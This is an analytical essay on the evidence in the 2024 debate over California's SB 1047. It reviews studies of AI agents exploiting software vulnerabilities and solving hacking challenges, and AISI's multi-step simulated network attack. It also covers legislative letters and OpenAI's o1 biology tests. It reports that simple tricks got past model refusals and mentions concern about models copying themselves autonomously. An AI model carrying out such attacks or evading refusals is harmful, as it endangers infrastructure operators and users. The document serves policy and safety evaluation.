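In June 2024, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, including Fang, tested whether AI agents could exploit weaknesses without being given the published descriptions (*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). One agent planned the attack and others specialised in particular kinds of weakness. The researchers made sure that the agents did not look the weaknesses up online. The agents exploited 42 percent of 14 weaknesses within five attempts and succeeded in 18 percent of single attempts. These figures come from the paper's March 2025 revision and may differ from those public in 2024.

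A zero-day weakness is normally one that the people running a system do not know about. These 14 were already public, and the researchers had exploited each of them by hand before the test. The agents were not told what the weaknesses were, but they did receive useful details such as a user account. The test shows that the agents have some ability to search for a weakness where one is known to exist.

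Outsiders could not easily check the February and April results because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts on ethical grounds, though they offered them to researchers on request. They also kept the February documents private. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of hacking agents that its authors later extended to cover this work, notes that the documents were not disclosed and checks whether each system's prompts are public so that others can reproduce it. Withholding the material was a reasonable precaution, but a legislator would have had to take the success rates largely on trust.

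### Hacking competitions as tests

The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested five publicly available models in April 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and published the results in May. Of the 105 capture-the-flag challenges AISI (2024) used, 83 were public ones for high-school students, 12 were public ones for university students, and 10 were new ones that experts wrote and AISI kept private. The models had a command line, a code interpreter and file-editing tools, plus specialised software for the harder challenges. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in one of three attempts.

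The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. They sometimes solved one class of university-level problem but made no progress on the rest. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which suggests that memorised solutions had not inflated the scores.

AISI did not name the models, so readers could not tell which developer's model had produced which result. Twelve challenges are also a small basis for judging university-level hacking ability, and AISI acknowledged that educational challenges might not test the most relevant skills. Two of its other results are relevant to the cyber clause. None of the models it tested on software tasks that take an expert more than four hours completed one. Simple tricks for getting around a model's refusals worked at least once in five attempts on almost every harmful question, so those refusals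 would have given little protection against a determined user.

In August, the month the Legislature passed the bill, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested models on harder challenges, using 40 from four recent professional-level competitions. It measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it had taken, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. Each model worked in a standard security-testing environment, with one attempt, at most 15 rounds of commands and no hints.

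Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5 (12.5 percent). No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes to solve.

The tight limits could have hidden some ability, since a model kept only its three most recent exchanges in memory. The paper's April 2025 revision includes runs with three attempts and other ways of connecting the model to the computer. Claude's best score rose only to 20 percent, and it still solved no challenge that had taken human competitors more than 11 minutes. But when the researchers broke the challenges into smaller questions, Claude solved a challenge that had taken human competitors just over two hours.

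The main objection to *Cybench* is that its challenges may not reflect real attacks. Zhang and colleagues argued that well-chosen challenges are good proxies for real hacking, and they included some based on weaknesses found in real software. But they acknowledged that a challenge typically tests one skill, whereas a real attack may combine several weaknesses.

| Tests | Tasks | Help for the model, besides basic tools | Best result |
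|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, February | 15 websites the researchers built | Six documents, detailed instructions | 73% within five attempts |
| Fang and colleagues, April | 15 public weaknesses in real software | Published description, web search | 87% within five attempts, 7% without the description |
| AISI, May | 105 challenges, mostly high-school level | Specialised software for harder challenges | Over half of the high-school set within three attempts |
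| Zhu and colleagues, June (2025 revision) | 14 public weaknesses in real software | Several specialised agents, documents, a user account | 42% within five attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues, August | 40 professional-level challenges | None in the main test | 17.5% in one attempt |

An advocate could have quoted a success rate of 87 percent and an opponent one of 12.5 percent, both for models in the GPT-4 family. The figures are compatible because they come from different tests. The model that scored 87 percent was given a description of each weakness and had five attempts to exploit it. The one that scored 12.5 percent had a single attempt at each puzzle and had to work it out without help.

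### Little use of the tests in Sacramento

Few people in the California debate seem to have cited any of these results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) came closest in its analysis for the 2 April hearing, which quoted a letter from the Center for AI Safety. The centre mentioned new demonstrations of agents that could write code and take "hundreds of independent actions without human oversight", but did not name them or give a success rate. It also quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models, on the need to check carefully whether systems more capable than GPT-4 could cause catastrophic harm, but the quotation included no test results.

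Senate staff had last checked their online references on 26 March, when only the first of the five papers was available. That paper could have helped them answer Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which had told the committee that the threats the bill addressed had "no basis in reality". Staff replied with public warnings from industry leaders and academics but cited no experiment.

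By the Assembly hearing on 18 June, the second Fang paper and AISI's results were also public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged that GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of a critical harm, but cited no hacking test to support this. In August the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*, a question-and-answer sheet on the amended bill, described the cyber clause without mentioning any test of the ability it covered.

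Both sides could have used these results. Supporters could have pointed out that GPT-4 solved 11 of the February tasks, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 solved one and eight open-source models solved none. That fits Wiener's argument that dangerous abilities appear as models grow. But it is weak evidence for a threshold, because the open-source models often failed just to operate the tools. By August, Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone could download, was solving 7.5 percent of the *Cybench* challenges.

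Opponents could have cited the 11-minute ceiling. Zhang and colleagues wrote that current agents posed less risk because they could not complete difficult tasks, but warned in the same passage that agents might soon substantially outclass existing hacking tools.

### From a solve rate to a dollar figure

Before most of these tests existed, the Future of Life Institute told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that preliminary testing could hardly assess whether damage would reach the clause's $500 million threshold. It wanted developers to examine any ability to facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure and reduce the risk, whether or not anyone could verify that the damage would exceed that amount. Its August sheet repeated the figure but not the objection.

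The institute was right, but as with the biology trials, the effect of the uncertainty depended on who had the burden of proof. Under the March text, a developer that could not estimate losses would have had trouble ruling out a loss of $500 million, so the untestable figure might have brought more models under the bill's extra safeguards. The enrolled text probably left the Attorney General to prove the risk, in which case the same uncertainty would have favoured the developer.

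A solve rate doesn't measure most of what determines the loss from an attack. Every challenge in these tests had a solution (Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a program for each *Cybench* task), so the rate is at best the chance of success when a suitable weakness exists. In a hypothetical case where one target in 20 has such a weakness and a model can exploit 80 percent of them, the model would break into only 4 percent of targets.

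The tasks were also short. Breaking into one website within ten minutes is at most the first step in an attack on a power company. The intruder would still have to reach the systems that control the equipment and do damage that engineers could not quickly repair. Security staff might also be trying to stop the intruder, whereas the isolated test environments of 2024 had no defenders.

The only large loss that Fang and colleagues mentioned in their April paper was a past theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers had used a form of one of the paper's 15 weaknesses, which the researchers recreated on an online-shop platform. The theft was a tenth of the bill's $500 million threshold, and an exchange might not count as critical infrastructure. But the Assembly's June wording let the state add up damage from "multiple related incidents", so a series of smaller attacks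 could have reached the threshold.

The size of each loss can matter far more than the solve rate. If each successful attack cost a small business $10,000, a model would need 50,000 successes to cause $500 million of damage, but a single successful attack on a regional electricity network could be enough. A developer could measure the same solve rate in both cases.

### A 32-step attack

Long attacks are much harder than short tasks because errors accumulate. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the attack is p³².

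| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeded on 95 percent of short tasks would still fail to complete this attack four times out of five. But a low completion rate is weak evidence that the next model will also usually fail, because raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent would almost quadruple the chance of completing the attack.

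The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty and are not independent, and an attacker can often retry a failed step. If the model could retry each failed step once, with the same 95 percent chance, it would succeed at each step 99.75 percent of the time and complete the attack 92 percent of the time. Defenders who respond to the first failure prevent that retry. They can also stop an attacker who makes no mistakes. If each step carried a 5 percent chance of detection, such an attacker would complete all 32 steps undetected only 19 percent of the time.

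AISI wrote in May 2024 that it was developing longer cyber tests in realistic scenarios. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, later built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, which completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described this as a step up in a field where performance was already improving quickly. In May a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

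By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI attributed such results to broad gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, other developers' models will probably acquire the same ability without special training in hacking.

Under the simple model above, 3 completions in 10 correspond to a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, and 6 in 10 to about 98.4 percent. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the April result and 26 to 88 percent for the May one. If two models each had a 50 percent chance of completing the attack, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so these runs alone do not establish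 that the newer version was better. They are much firmer evidence that a model can complete an attack of this length, because a single completion is enough to show that.

Given these results, the 2024 objection that models could manage only short tasks no longer holds. The results also support the direction of Wiener's extrapolation, at least for hacking, but they were not available in 2024 and do not show that 10^26 operations was the right threshold.

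AISI designed the simulated network so that an attack could succeed, and real networks vary in how many weaknesses they have. Completing the simulation does not show that a model could get past a security team actively looking for it. The simulation also causes no real losses to measure. To relate 6 completions in 10 to the $500 million clause, an analyst would need to know how many infrastructure operators run networks like the simulated one, how quickly their staff detect intruders, and what each hour of lost service costs. Utilities and their insurers probably have more of that information than AI developers do.

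## Hearings and letters on SB 1047, April to August 2024

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agreed on more than their language suggests. Wiener did not claim that any existing model could cause a critical harm, and people on both sides thought that methods for testing models were immature. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof before the state acted. Wiener wanted developers of very large models to test them and justify releasing them. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the bill's most prominent critic in Congress, wanted better evidence of danger before California imposed those duties. Anthropic, whose models the bill would have regulated, proposed leaving most of the question to a court after a disaster.

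### The case for testing larger models

In the April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener did not say what the "warning signs" in current models were. He concluded from them only that it was prudent to test models above 10^26 operations before release, because "without testing it is impossible to rule out" that the next generation would be dangerous. This argument requires only that nobody can tell in advance whether a model is dangerous and that finding out is worthwhile, so someone could accept it and still expect the next model to be harmless.

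The METR statement that the Center for AI Safety quoted in his support rested on similar reasoning. METR, which had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, wrote that it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. Earlier models had been so limited that nobody needed an experiment to rule out a catastrophe, and METR believed this was ceasing to be true. The statement gave a good reason to test new models but no estimate of what the tests would find. METR published it in March 2023, a year before the hearing, so it did not draw on tests of models released since.

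The March text required a developer to decide before training began whether it could rule out a hazardous capability, and to adopt safeguards first if it could not. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Committee staff answered that developers only had to determine *whether* they could rule out the capability. Staff expected that most could not do so before training, but said they could still train the model with the safeguards in place.

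That answer resolves the catch-22, but it also shows that the bill placed the burden of proof on developers. The state would treat a model above the threshold as potentially hazardous until its developer showed otherwise. Staff quoted a similar principle from TechEquity, an advocacy group: "The burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers".

### The reply to "speculative fiction"

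Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It also objected that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harms caused by other people using their models.

Staff replied that this stood in direct contrast to "very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics". They quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Staff also quoted Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements of the bill. Hinton argued that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would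 have predicted how far AI would progress.

Expert opinion is evidence, particularly when some of the experts run companies that hold unpublished test results. It was enough to rebut the claim that only fantasists worried about AI. But the 2023 statement is a single sentence about extinction, with no probability, date or mechanism, and the bill dealt with lesser harms such as a $500 million cyberattack. A legislator would have learned little from the statement about whether a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone make a weapon.

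Staff came closer to making an argument about evidence when they quoted a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. The center argued that governments had to act early because AI develops faster than policy and it is hard to predict what a new system will be able to do at a specific task. That unpredictability is a reason to test new models, but it also makes it harder to say in advance which models need testing.

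### The Assembly committee's June analysis

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their June analysis with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories listed dangers as severe as human extinction and wrote that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Assembly staff reprinted several pages of the Senate analysis, including the extinction statement, to make the general case that AI was dangerous.

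The employees' letter has more bearing on the burden of proof than the statements by famous scientists. Its signatories complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about their systems' risks. If developers hold most of the evidence, making the state prove danger before it can require tests rewards developers for withholding that evidence. But the letter contained no test results that would help the committee decide how large the risk was.

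The technical sources that Assembly staff added mostly concerned the size of models. Staff used an investment firm's article to estimate how much computation the largest models had needed. They used leaked specifications of GPT-4, which they admitted might be unreliable, to estimate how much text OpenAI had trained it on. They compared the leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) with OpenAI's guidance that about 200,000 tokens of extra training, about one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

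The bill made the original developer responsible for versions that other people had retrained, provided the retraining used less than nearly a third of the computation that defined a covered model. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes. The comparison shows how much a developer's tests might miss if they covered only the model as released. It does not show that a little retraining would produce a model that gives advice on weapons, because a change in behaviour need not be dangerous.

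The committee nevertheless made the bill's duties harder to avoid. Until June, a developer was exempt if it could give "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. Staff wanted to remove this exemption, arguing that it made little sense in a bill that assumed models to be "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". Under the amended text, a developer would have had to assess its model and maintain a protocol even if it had excellent evidence that the model was safe.

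This seems inconsistent with the staff's admission that models of that size might prove harmless, but it is easier to defend if the duties were a way to gather evidence. Staff described them as "basic risk assessments", and the state body that would revise the threshold was to use what developers had learned about their models.

### The letters from Congress

Lofgren, of San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but argued that this bill was not based on sound evidence (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

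Lofgren argued that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the mass-casualty kind from advanced models, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the social effects of openly released models, which found that existing research was insufficient to establish how much risk such models added to that of older technology. This finding supports her statement that evidence was scarce, but it does not imply that the added risk was small.

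Her other objection was that the tests were not good enough for the law to depend on them. No standardised evaluation let a developer "confirm with confidence" that a model could cause a critical harm, and the bill referred developers to unfinished federal and industry guidance. This is the stronger objection because it holds even if the danger is real. A developer cannot meet its burden of proof with a test that nobody knows how to interpret, and a court would struggle to use that test to decide whether the developer had tried hard enough.

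Lofgren also cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that the government monitor openly released models but not restrict them for now. She treated this as evidence against the bill's precautions. But monitoring requires information about what models can do, and SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have produced some of it.

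Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, asked Newsom in a letter on 15 August to veto the bill. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy", according to ArcaMax's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with extensive amendments the same day, so the letter addressed the earlier text.

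Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) therefore wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Palo Alto, had also signed the letter to Newsom. She and Lofgren welcomed the amendments but still saw "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". They proposed federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

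The proposal makes sense for biological and chemical weapons if, as OpenAI had inferred, the main obstacles are materials and laboratory skill. It does nothing to prevent cyberattacks, which require only a computer and an internet connection.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that a developer in another state could still release a model openly and Californians could download it. Wiener had already pointed out to Lofgren that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. That left a gap only for developers that did no business in the state, and few companies able to spend $100 million on training would have been among them.

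They also praised a new requirement for public reporting, which they thought would improve transparency about frontier systems "and their true risks". On this point they were close to Wiener, accepting that developers had information the public lacked and that a state law could make them disclose some of it. They objected to the duties that went beyond disclosure.

### Wiener's evidence

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He rejected the description of the risks as hypothetical and called them "well-documented and acknowledged by the developers of our most advanced frontier models". His examples were the creation of new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

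For biological weapons, Wiener relied mainly on a Bloomberg article from nine days earlier. He wrote that national security experts had shown advanced models to be "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability". He also quoted a tester who thought the tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Another quotation came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the classroom exercise, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. These are informed opinions, and testers often notice an improvement before anyone publishes a measurement of it. But Wiener gave no score or comparison group to support the tester's remark, and Esvelt was making a forecast.

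Wiener also cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. OpenAI's card reported tests by outside experts, who concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not sufficient to produce such a weapon but could change the information available to someone trying. Amodei had told senators in July 2023 that current systems could fill in some of the steps of a biological attack, and that a straightforward extrapolation suggested they might fill in all of them within two to three years. NIST recommended that developers test for the danger.

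Together, these sources justified concern about future models, but they do not support Wiener's claim that experts had shown a dangerous level to be near. He did not mention the RAND and OpenAI trials, whose inconclusive results would have complicated that claim.

Wiener was more persuasive about standards. He pointed to NIST's detailed July draft on the misuse of powerful models, and to testing commitments that the largest developers had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that if legislators insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all". This is a weakness in Lofgren's argument, because she did not say what result, or what degree of agreement among scientists, would be enough to justify a law, so legislators could not have known when to stop waiting.

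His own summary of the bill, however, omitted its ban on releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. He wrote that developers would have to test their models and take reasonable steps against any dangerous ability they found, duties he called "modest and straightforward". A developer can carry out a promised test with imperfect methods and report what it found, but it needs much more confidence in the result to decide whether to withhold a product worth billions of dollars.

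### Endorsements and other objections

On the day Lofgren wrote her first letter, Hinton and Bengio wrote to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and expressed deep concern about the next generation of AI.

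By then, famous scientists were on both sides of the debate. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Senate staff had quoted in April on universities' lack of computing power, published an opinion article against the bill. According to CalChamber (2024), the website of the California Chamber of Commerce, she warned that the bill's restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She feared that students would lose access to models they could study, and that a "kill switch" would discourage them further.

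The passages that CalChamber quoted concern the bill's costs and do not dispute that a future model might be dangerous. Her fear about the kill switch seems to have been misplaced, since the June amendments limited the shutdown duty to models that a developer controlled, which would have excluded a copy on a university's computers. Her broader worry was more reasonable, because a developer that might be liable for what strangers did with a released model could decide not to release it, regardless of the shutdown clause.

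In late August, a coalition of advocacy groups objected on principle in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), complaining that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They considered the harms theoretical because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. After the Assembly vote, a Chamber of Progress spokesman compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Chamber of Progress had held the same position since April, although the bill had changed a good deal.

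OpenAI also opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. These arguments did not depend on whether the risk was real. OpenAI would have found it awkward to dispute the need for testing, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in 2023 that companies should test powerful models before release and publish the results. California Senate staff had quoted that testimony in April.

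Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. On national security, he quoted John Shanahan and Andrew Weber, two former defence officials who supported the bill. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Weber had overseen the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes as an assistant secretary of defense.

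Shanahan described the bill as a balanced and practical way to address near-term risks. Weber worried that a foreign adversary might steal a powerful model, and he praised the bill's security requirements. Both men knew the relevant threats well, and their support made it hard to dismiss the bill as a response to science fiction. Neither man cited a test in his statement. Weber's point is also hard to assess with the uplift studies, because a hostile government already employs weapons scientists and skilled hackers. A model might save these experts a great deal of time even if it barely helps beginners, or it might help beginners much more than experts.

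### Anthropic's case for liability after the fact

Anthropic shared Wiener's expectation of danger and Lofgren's doubts about the tests. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that current systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm but would very probably become capable of it in the near future. It did not think companies had enough incentive to prevent such harm on their own, but it would not support the bill unless the Legislature amended it.

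Anthropic had spent months writing a policy for testing its models and adding safeguards as they became more capable, and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It reasoned that if a company with direct access to the models could not write clear rules at the first attempt, a new state agency would probably do worse, and that requirements enforced by lawsuit might then force every developer to use a poor method for years.

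Anthropic proposed that each developer of a model costing over $100 million write and publish its own safety protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to publish or carry out the protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality. If the protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

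Anthropic compared a model with a laptop to explain why a developer should be held responsible for another person's crime. Courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its product, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help. In Anthropic's view, developers therefore have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures against that misuse.

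Anthropic's proposal would have changed what had to be proved and when. Under the bill as it stood in July, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk, and the state could challenge it before any harm occurred, so both sides would have argued over predictions. Under Anthropic's version, a court would have known that the harm had happened and roughly what it had cost, and would not have had to guess from a test score whether an attack might cause more than $500 million in damage. The hard questions would have been whether the model had made a material difference and whether better precautions would have prevented the harm.

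Anthropic thought this should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline, at their own risk, to spend money on dangers they did not believe in. That freedom is a reason for readers worried about catastrophes to hesitate, because the developers least concerned about a danger are presumably among the most likely to cause it. The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect on a developer who is sure the harm will never happen.

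Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would save society four times as much in expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, and Anthropic's August letter mentioned insurance regulation as one possible mechanism.

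One of the smaller changes it requested would have made the evidence worse. It asked the state to relax its expectation that developers' tests be precise and independently reproducible, because methods were changing quickly and a training run could last months. Those reasons were fair, but if nobody outside the company can repeat a test, it is harder for the Attorney General to show that a risk is imminent and for a court to decide years later whether the developer should have known about it.

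The August amendments adopted part of the proposal. They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and changed the standard for developers to "reasonable care". Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August and signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain. It was still worried about the rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

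Anthropic agreed with Lofgren that the immaturity of the science was a reason to avoid detailed rules. Lofgren wanted further study before a law, but Anthropic thought a law that made companies write safety plans, and took those plans into account after a disaster, would give them a reason to develop the missing science instead of spending everything on more capable models.

Anthropic's August letter also said that its work with experts in biological defence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Anthropic published no data with this estimate, and the governor could not have checked it. The company's interests were mixed, since regulation would cost it money but might cost its less cautious competitors more, and a warning about powerful AI also advertises the power of its products. Anthropic itself wrote that the public and lawmakers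 could not verify the results of tests by companies across the industry.

### What a record without disasters can show

Several opponents argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that no model had caused mass casualties. But the bill applied to models larger than any known to exist. Models that had not yet been trained could not have harmed anyone, so the lack of past casualties is weak evidence of whether the next generation would be safe or dangerous.

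The absence of mass harms is some evidence about the models people were already using, but weaker evidence than one might expect. When Lofgren wrote to Wiener, GPT-4 had been available for about 1.4 years. If models like it caused mass harms at random at an average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in that time would be e^(−1.4r).

| Assumed rate of mass harms | Chance of none in 1.4 years |
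|---|---|
| One every ten years | 87% |
| One every two years | 50% |
| One a year | 25% |
| Two a year | 6% |

By the usual 95 percent standard, the record rules out only rates above about two a year, and nobody in the debate proposed a rate close to that. The scarcity of attempts at biological terrorism is much better evidence that the rate was low, because it covers decades, although it too comes from a period without the larger models.

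A better argument for opponents was that, without a record of harm, supporters had to show the danger in some other way. By August, supporters had offered expert statements, press reports and companies' forecasts, while the burdens that Li and Lofgren described would begin as soon as the law took effect. Lofgren called for a framework "based on empirical data" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). That demand is reasonable if the data can include tests of what models can do, but if it means data on disasters, the state could act only after the first one.

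Her two objections also weaken each other. If tests were too crude to detect a dangerous ability with confidence, that partly explained the shortage of scientific evidence of danger, and the shortage offered little reassurance. Crude tests were a problem for Wiener too, because his warning signs came from them.

The more a legal requirement costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be. In a hypothetical case where testing and securing a model costs $10 million, a 2 percent chance of preventing a $500 million loss would justify the expense, even before counting any lives saved. Uncertain warning signs might well support a 2 percent estimate. Forbidding the release of a useful model can cost its developer and users billions of dollars, so it would require far better evidence. SB 1047 contained both kinds of requirement, and people who argued about "the evidence" for the bill as a whole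 were often arguing about different parts of it.

### From smaller models to larger ones

Wiener's argument also depended on treating the abilities of smaller models as evidence about larger ones. Lofgren and Eshoo disputed this in a footnote to their letter of 19 August, writing that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" in language models, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

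In that paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tasks. On a task with ten steps that must all be correct, for example, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 95 percent raises the completion rate from about 0.1 to 60 percent. Recording only completed tasks can therefore make steady improvement on the individual steps look like a sudden leap. The paper does not show that larger models fail to gain new abilities.

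If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their finding supports Wiener in one respect, because someone who measures the individual steps of a task can see a dangerous ability coming. That would justify testing models before they could complete an attack, which is roughly what Wiener meant by warning signs. But an attacker needs the whole task to work, so the practical danger could still rise abruptly while the underlying skill improved smoothly.

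To predict danger from such signs, a researcher would need to test the same relevant skill in the same way across models of several sizes, and know how much skill an attack required. In hacking research, the closest thing to this by August 2024 was the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. But two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and these two differed in more than the computation used to train them. OpenAI's biology trial had not reliably detected help even from GPT-4. A legislator could reasonably have expected larger models to be better at hacking and, with less confidence, more helpful for making weapons, but could not have derived a figure of 10^26 from either body of research.

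SB 1047's computation threshold could also have excluded dangerous models. Assembly staff had written in June that better training data and design might one day enable a model trained with only 10^25 operations to cause a critical harm. Such a model would have been below the threshold, so the bill would not have required its developer to look for the warning signs.

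## The o1 system card and the veto of September 2024

On 12 September 2024, two weeks after the Legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes it as an early version of a model called o1. In the system card for o1-preview and a faster version, o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) rated both models "medium" for CBRN risk. Wiener's evidence on biological weapons in August had come mainly from a press article, but supporters could now cite a developer's own tests. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

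### What "medium" meant

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The framework has four levels (low, medium, high and critical), which OpenAI applies separately to cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or lower with safeguards in place, so o1 was at the top of the range permitted for release. OpenAI may continue to develop a model only if the rating is high or lower.

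OpenAI had already given GPT-4o the same overall rating as o1, medium. But the CBRN rating changed; it had been low for GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

The medium rating meant that the models could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". OpenAI considered this risk limited because these experts already know a great deal, but thought it might be "a leading indicator of future developments". OpenAI concluded that the models did not enable novices to create a biological threat, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

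OpenAI based the CBRN rating on biology. It focused on biological weapons because it thought they had the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. It ran some chemistry question sets but did not publish the scores, and it reported no tests on radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The biology tests

The table gives the main scores. The o1-mini and o1-preview scores come from research versions without the safety training that OpenAI gave the released models.

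| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges found the model's answer more accurate than a human expert's | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Judges found it easier to understand | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Judges found it easier to carry out in a laboratory | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 57.4% | 63.9% | 74.5% |
| Planning gene-cloning work (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
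| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 70.0% | 69.1% |

For the first three rows, 44 biology experts compared a model's long answers with answers written by human experts who had internet access. The human answers set a demanding standard because OpenAI used only the three highest-scoring ones for each question. But nobody carried out the procedures, so "easier to carry out" reflects only an expert's impression from reading the answers.

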